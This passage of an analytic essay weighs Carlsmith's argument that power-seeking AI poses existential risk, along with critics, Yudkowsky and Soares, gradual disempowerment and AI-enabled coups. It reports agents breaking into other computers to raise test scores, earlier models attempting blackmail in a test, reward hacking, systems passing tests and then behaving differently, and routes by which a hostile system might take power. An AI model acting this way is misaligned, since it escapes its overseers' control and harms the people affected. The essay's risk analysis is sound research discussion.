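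A catastrophe could also happen without all of the premises being true. For example, a dangerous system might escape before anyone decided to release it. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low.

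*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, suggests that the estimate would be higher if people asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid a particular catastrophe. If there are three safeguards, each with an independent 80% chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8% (0.2³) when any one of them is enough to prevent it, but 49% (1 − 0.8³) when all three must work. People who agree on how reliable each safeguard is can therefore still disagree widely about the risk.

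Other biases may push the estimate up. Carlsmith acknowledges that he talks about AI mostly with people who worry about it, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. Readers can therefore learn little from the 5% alone. His premises are more useful, because a critic can say which one fails.

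### Whether anyone will build such systems

AI systems already have several of the abilities in Carlsmith's definition. They have out-argued world-champion debaters, broken into a hardened test network and found weaknesses in cryptography. The best can complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. In July, agents treated access to other people's computers as a means to a better test score, which is at least a crude form of strategic awareness. Nobody has shown a single system that combines these abilities well enough to gain lasting power outside a test. But 2070 is more than four decades away, so the 65% estimate now looks low.

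The political scientist Milton Mueller rejects the idea behind this premise. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) argues that AGI is an illusion that distracts governments. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), an earlier version of the article identified three fallacies, including the belief that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses "AGI" without defining it, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't need the concept. A system that surpassed everyone at hacking, persuasion and scientific research would satisfy the premise even if it lacked other human abilities, such as making a cup of coffee.

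Carlsmith's main doubt about the incentives to build planning agents was that collections of narrow tools might do the same work. That looks less likely now that companies compete to sell agents that work alone for hours. A stronger objection is that businesses will be slow to trust agents with anything important. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed AI was boring or unimportant.

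Good evidence shows that adoption lags behind invention. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Arvind Narayanan cited OpenAI's chief executive, who admitted that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its more advanced reasoning models on a given day. Those figures date from 2025, but the modest rise in programmers' software releases fits the same pattern. Narayanan doesn't expect even self-improving AI to be an exception.

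Some readers adopted this view in August 2025 because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that one product should not change anyone's mind about how AI will develop. By the same reasoning, a single impressive model doesn't refute their view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

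Slow adoption is a better reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment than to Carlsmith's argument. If the economy takes decades to adopt AI, people have time to adapt, but this doesn't slow what happens inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI, where a new model can cause trouble before it has any customers. AI companies are also the first to use their own models, including for research on the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might make people more likely to lose control.

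### Whether developers can make them safe

Every AI system is probably misaligned to some degree, but the argument requires severe misalignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It would be misaligned but very unlikely to overthrow anyone. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on training producing systems that care far too little about whether people keep control of their future.

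Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Developers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic, because language models understand instructions far better than those simple agents did. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, now an old model, and it refused on the grounds that the point of a cure is to prevent suffering.

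A model's ability to understand what people want is a good reply to the idea that a very intelligent machine would take every order literally. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do what they want, because agents in July called their attack unethical in their reasoning and most joined it anyway.

However, developers have had some success at preventing harmful behavior. Newer Claude models no longer attempt blackmail in a well-known test where earlier ones did, and OpenAI's agents rarely attack forbidden targets when they run with the company's normal safeguards. According to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 70% or so chance that current training methods will leave the large majority of powerful AI systems aligned. Even then, a minority would be misaligned, and the estimate implies about a 30% chance that the methods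 fail more widely.

People inside the companies are not confident either. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Carlsmith thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky or to use weaker AI systems to solve the problem. Those systems might make mistakes that people can't detect, or work against the people relying on them. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but the observed behaviour and the lack of a tested solution make 40% hard to dismiss as too high.

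### From breaking rules to seeking power

The premise about power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Mueller considers it a fallacy to attribute human desires such as self-preservation to machines, but the argument doesn't require a machine to want anything in the human sense. A chess program, for example, defends its queen because losing the queen makes winning less likely.

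Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove a version of the idea mathematically. In a simplified example, a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is the best choice three times out of four. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, staying on would be best 99% of the time. So for most possible goals, a machine does better by keeping its options open.

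Thorstad argues that such theorems, like the informal arguments, prove too little. Showing that power would help a system achieve its goals doesn't show that the system will pursue power, let alone pursue it until humanity has none. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The example with four outcomes has a further weakness, since developers don't pick goals at random and a machine that avoids switching itself off is very far from taking over the world.

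This is the strongest objection to the premise, but Thorstad asks for somewhat more than the premise requires. He wants proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic power, while Carlsmith claims only that some would. If developers released 1,000 independently trained systems and each had a 0.1% chance of seeking such power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Real systems are not independent, because most are copies of a few models, and one dangerous system among many safe ones would face a lot of opposition. Still, Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence normally leads to power-seeking, but a weaker reason to think that power-seeking will never occur.

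The observed behaviour falls between the two positions. The July agents sought access to other computers as a means to an end, much as the theory predicts. But they tried to gain power over a scoring program, not people, and they did far less than $1 trillion of damage.

### Whether people could stop them

Carlsmith himself thinks that even very damaging AI systems would probably fail to disempower everyone. He expects smaller disasters first, which would lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have restrained technologies before. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and ethical concerns have largely kept people from cloning humans.

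The events of 2026 are an early test of this hope, with mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work and tightened their security after the summer's break-ins, but OpenAI had another security failure two months later. Problems are also harder to correct when a cautious company loses customers to a careless one, or when capabilities improve faster than governments can respond. A system might also behave well until people could no longer stop it, so there might be no useful warning.

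The remaining fallacy Mueller describes is the assumption that superior calculation gives a system unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. He is right that cleverness alone doesn't move armies or build factories. Carlsmith largely agrees, and lists what a hostile system would need, including money, computing power, human helpers and automated machinery. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. But such a system could earn or steal money, pay people to act for it, and copy itself, which human conspirators can't do. Its chances of success would depend heavily on how much of the economy people had already automated.

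Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep control without first solving alignment. A company that wants to use AI for important decisions can limit the system's access, monitor it and require good results on less important work first. People handle most risky technology this way, and it would stop many failures. However, a system that recognises tests may pass them all and then behave differently, and the agents in July caused harm before anyone had trusted them with a real job. Their essay mainly recommends resilience, including measures that many safety researchers also favour, such as incident reporting.

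Mueller prefers separate rules for each use of AI. Malone, in *AI existential threat debunked*, gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI and copyright. Georgia Tech, where Mueller teaches, quotes him as saying that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political effects. He may be right, and specialist rules suit harms such as biased medical software. But no profession is responsible for an agent that breaks out of a company's test, so his proposal doesn't cover the kind of case that the loss-of-control argument is about.

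Some philosophers also question whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, since the machines might be wiser than people or have better lives. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he worries about people losing it by accident to systems whose goals nobody chose. A reader who finds such an accidental loss acceptable will reject his conclusion whatever the evidence about AI.

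### The claim that everyone would die

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's will kill everyone. In their view, engineers train an AI system but do not design its goals, so it will end up with preferences that nobody intended. A superintelligent system would then use the world's resources to satisfy those preferences, and humanity would get no second attempt. They want governments to stop such development worldwide.

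Their claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so Carlsmith's first two premises can be set aside. Their near-certainty should therefore be compared with the 9.9% that his remaining numbers give. To reach 95%, the premises about alignment, power-seeking and disempowerment would each need a probability of about 98%, even if the result were certain to be a catastrophe.

The book's argument relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, yet people invented contraception and often choose to have none. Similarly, a system trained to please people might end up pursuing something else. The founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, including Ege Erdil, reply that evolution changes only genes, while training adjusts a whole neural network directly, which gives developers more control. They also complain that the book cites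 almost no empirical research. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised it for not updating an old argument enough after a decade of progress in machine learning.

Defenders answer that developers can adjust every connection in a network, but use a simple score to guide the changes and don't know what each connection does. Reward hacking shows that a system can score well without behaving well. This makes unintended goals plausible, but it doesn't show that nearly all such goals would be deadly, or that developers couldn't correct them in weaker systems first. The book gives reasons to fear superintelligence, but they are far too weak to justify the certainty of its conclusion.

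### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control gradually, without any system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves steadily and appears to be aligned. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions and producing culture.
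2. Companies and governments that hand over this work outcompete those that don't.
3. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. When they no longer need people, they gradually stop serving them.
5. By the time people object, they lack the power to reverse it.

If a retailer lets AI set its prices every minute while a rival's managers set theirs at a weekly meeting, the rival must copy the system or lose customers. Its managers may keep their titles, but they will be approving thousands of decisions they can't check. This would happen without anyone seizing control, and each step would make commercial sense.

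There is solid evidence that people hand over work to AI, although the effect on employment is small so far. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, human review of new code became less common as AI review spread. There is also some evidence that people hand over personal judgement. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

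Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the rise may partly reflect a change in who submits ratings. Users rated these cases more favorably than average, so developers may encourage the problem if they train models to win approval. Sharma and colleagues measured mostly the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did afterwards. Two of the four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study supports the idea that people sometimes welcome a loss of independence, but individual cases such as copying a love letter don't show that a society could lose the ability to govern itself.

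Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions neglect people they don't need. Governments that rely on oil money and need little tax tend to be less democratic, though researchers dispute how much of this oil causes. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if they are already strong.

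A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objects that people would still own the companies, so shareholders would receive the profits from AI's work and spend them as they liked. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes this. Ownership is a legal right that depends on courts and police to enforce it, and those are among the institutions that might drift. Most people also own few shares, so even if the objection is correct, ownership would protect a wealthy minority far better than everyone else.

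The sociological objection is stronger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and new laws. People would notice what was happening and fight over it. Polls support this view, since large majorities of Americans already want independent safety standards and slower development. However, resistance may not work if it comes late, because a strike threatens an employer only while the employer still needs the strikers. Jedlička also thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

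*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this path about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or by an extreme concentration of power. It also suggests handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is reasonable for decisions people can reverse, but the fifth step of the argument is about irreversible ones, and the evidence for that step consists entirely of projections.

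### Control by a few people

AI could also help a small group of people seize power. Dictators and plotters have depended on others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, there might be no one in a position to refuse such orders.

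Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways such "AI-enabled coups" could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI that obeys only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the government might then install copies of it throughout the army. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

Better alignment would not necessarily help, because a perfectly obedient AI system is ideal for someone trying to seize power. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training could remove the refusal. Competition between companies and independent inspection of models offer more protection. A policy meant to prevent a takeover by AI could weaken that protection if it allowed only one group to build advanced systems. Carlsmith supports restraining AI development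 but acknowledges that doing so could make extreme concentrations of power more likely.

People have seized power throughout history, so this argument doesn't have to assume a new motive. AI companies already keep their strongest models to themselves, and some AI agents can hack and persuade very well. But every army still depends on people, and a coup that replaced soldiers with machines would require robots and automated weapons far more capable than those in use. This argument, like Carlsmith's, therefore depends on predictions about future AI, but it doesn't need his most disputed premise, that AI systems will seek power for themselves.

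### The premises on which people disagree

Two people can agree that companies will build APS systems and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose one gives a 10% chance to the premise that alignment is much harder than usefulness, 30% to power-seeking that causes trillion-dollar damage, and 10% to permanent disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, the risk is about 0.3%. If the other person gives each of those three premises 80%, the risk is about 49%. Higher scores on capability tests would do little to settle their disagreement. It would help more to see whether rule-breaking becomes rarer or more ambitious as agents improve, and whether companies catch it sooner.

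Disagreement about the gradual version is over whether institutions would keep serving people they no longer need, and whether people would resist while they could still win. The argument about a small group taking control depends on whether AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a ruler now needs, and do so before anyone put checks on who controls it.
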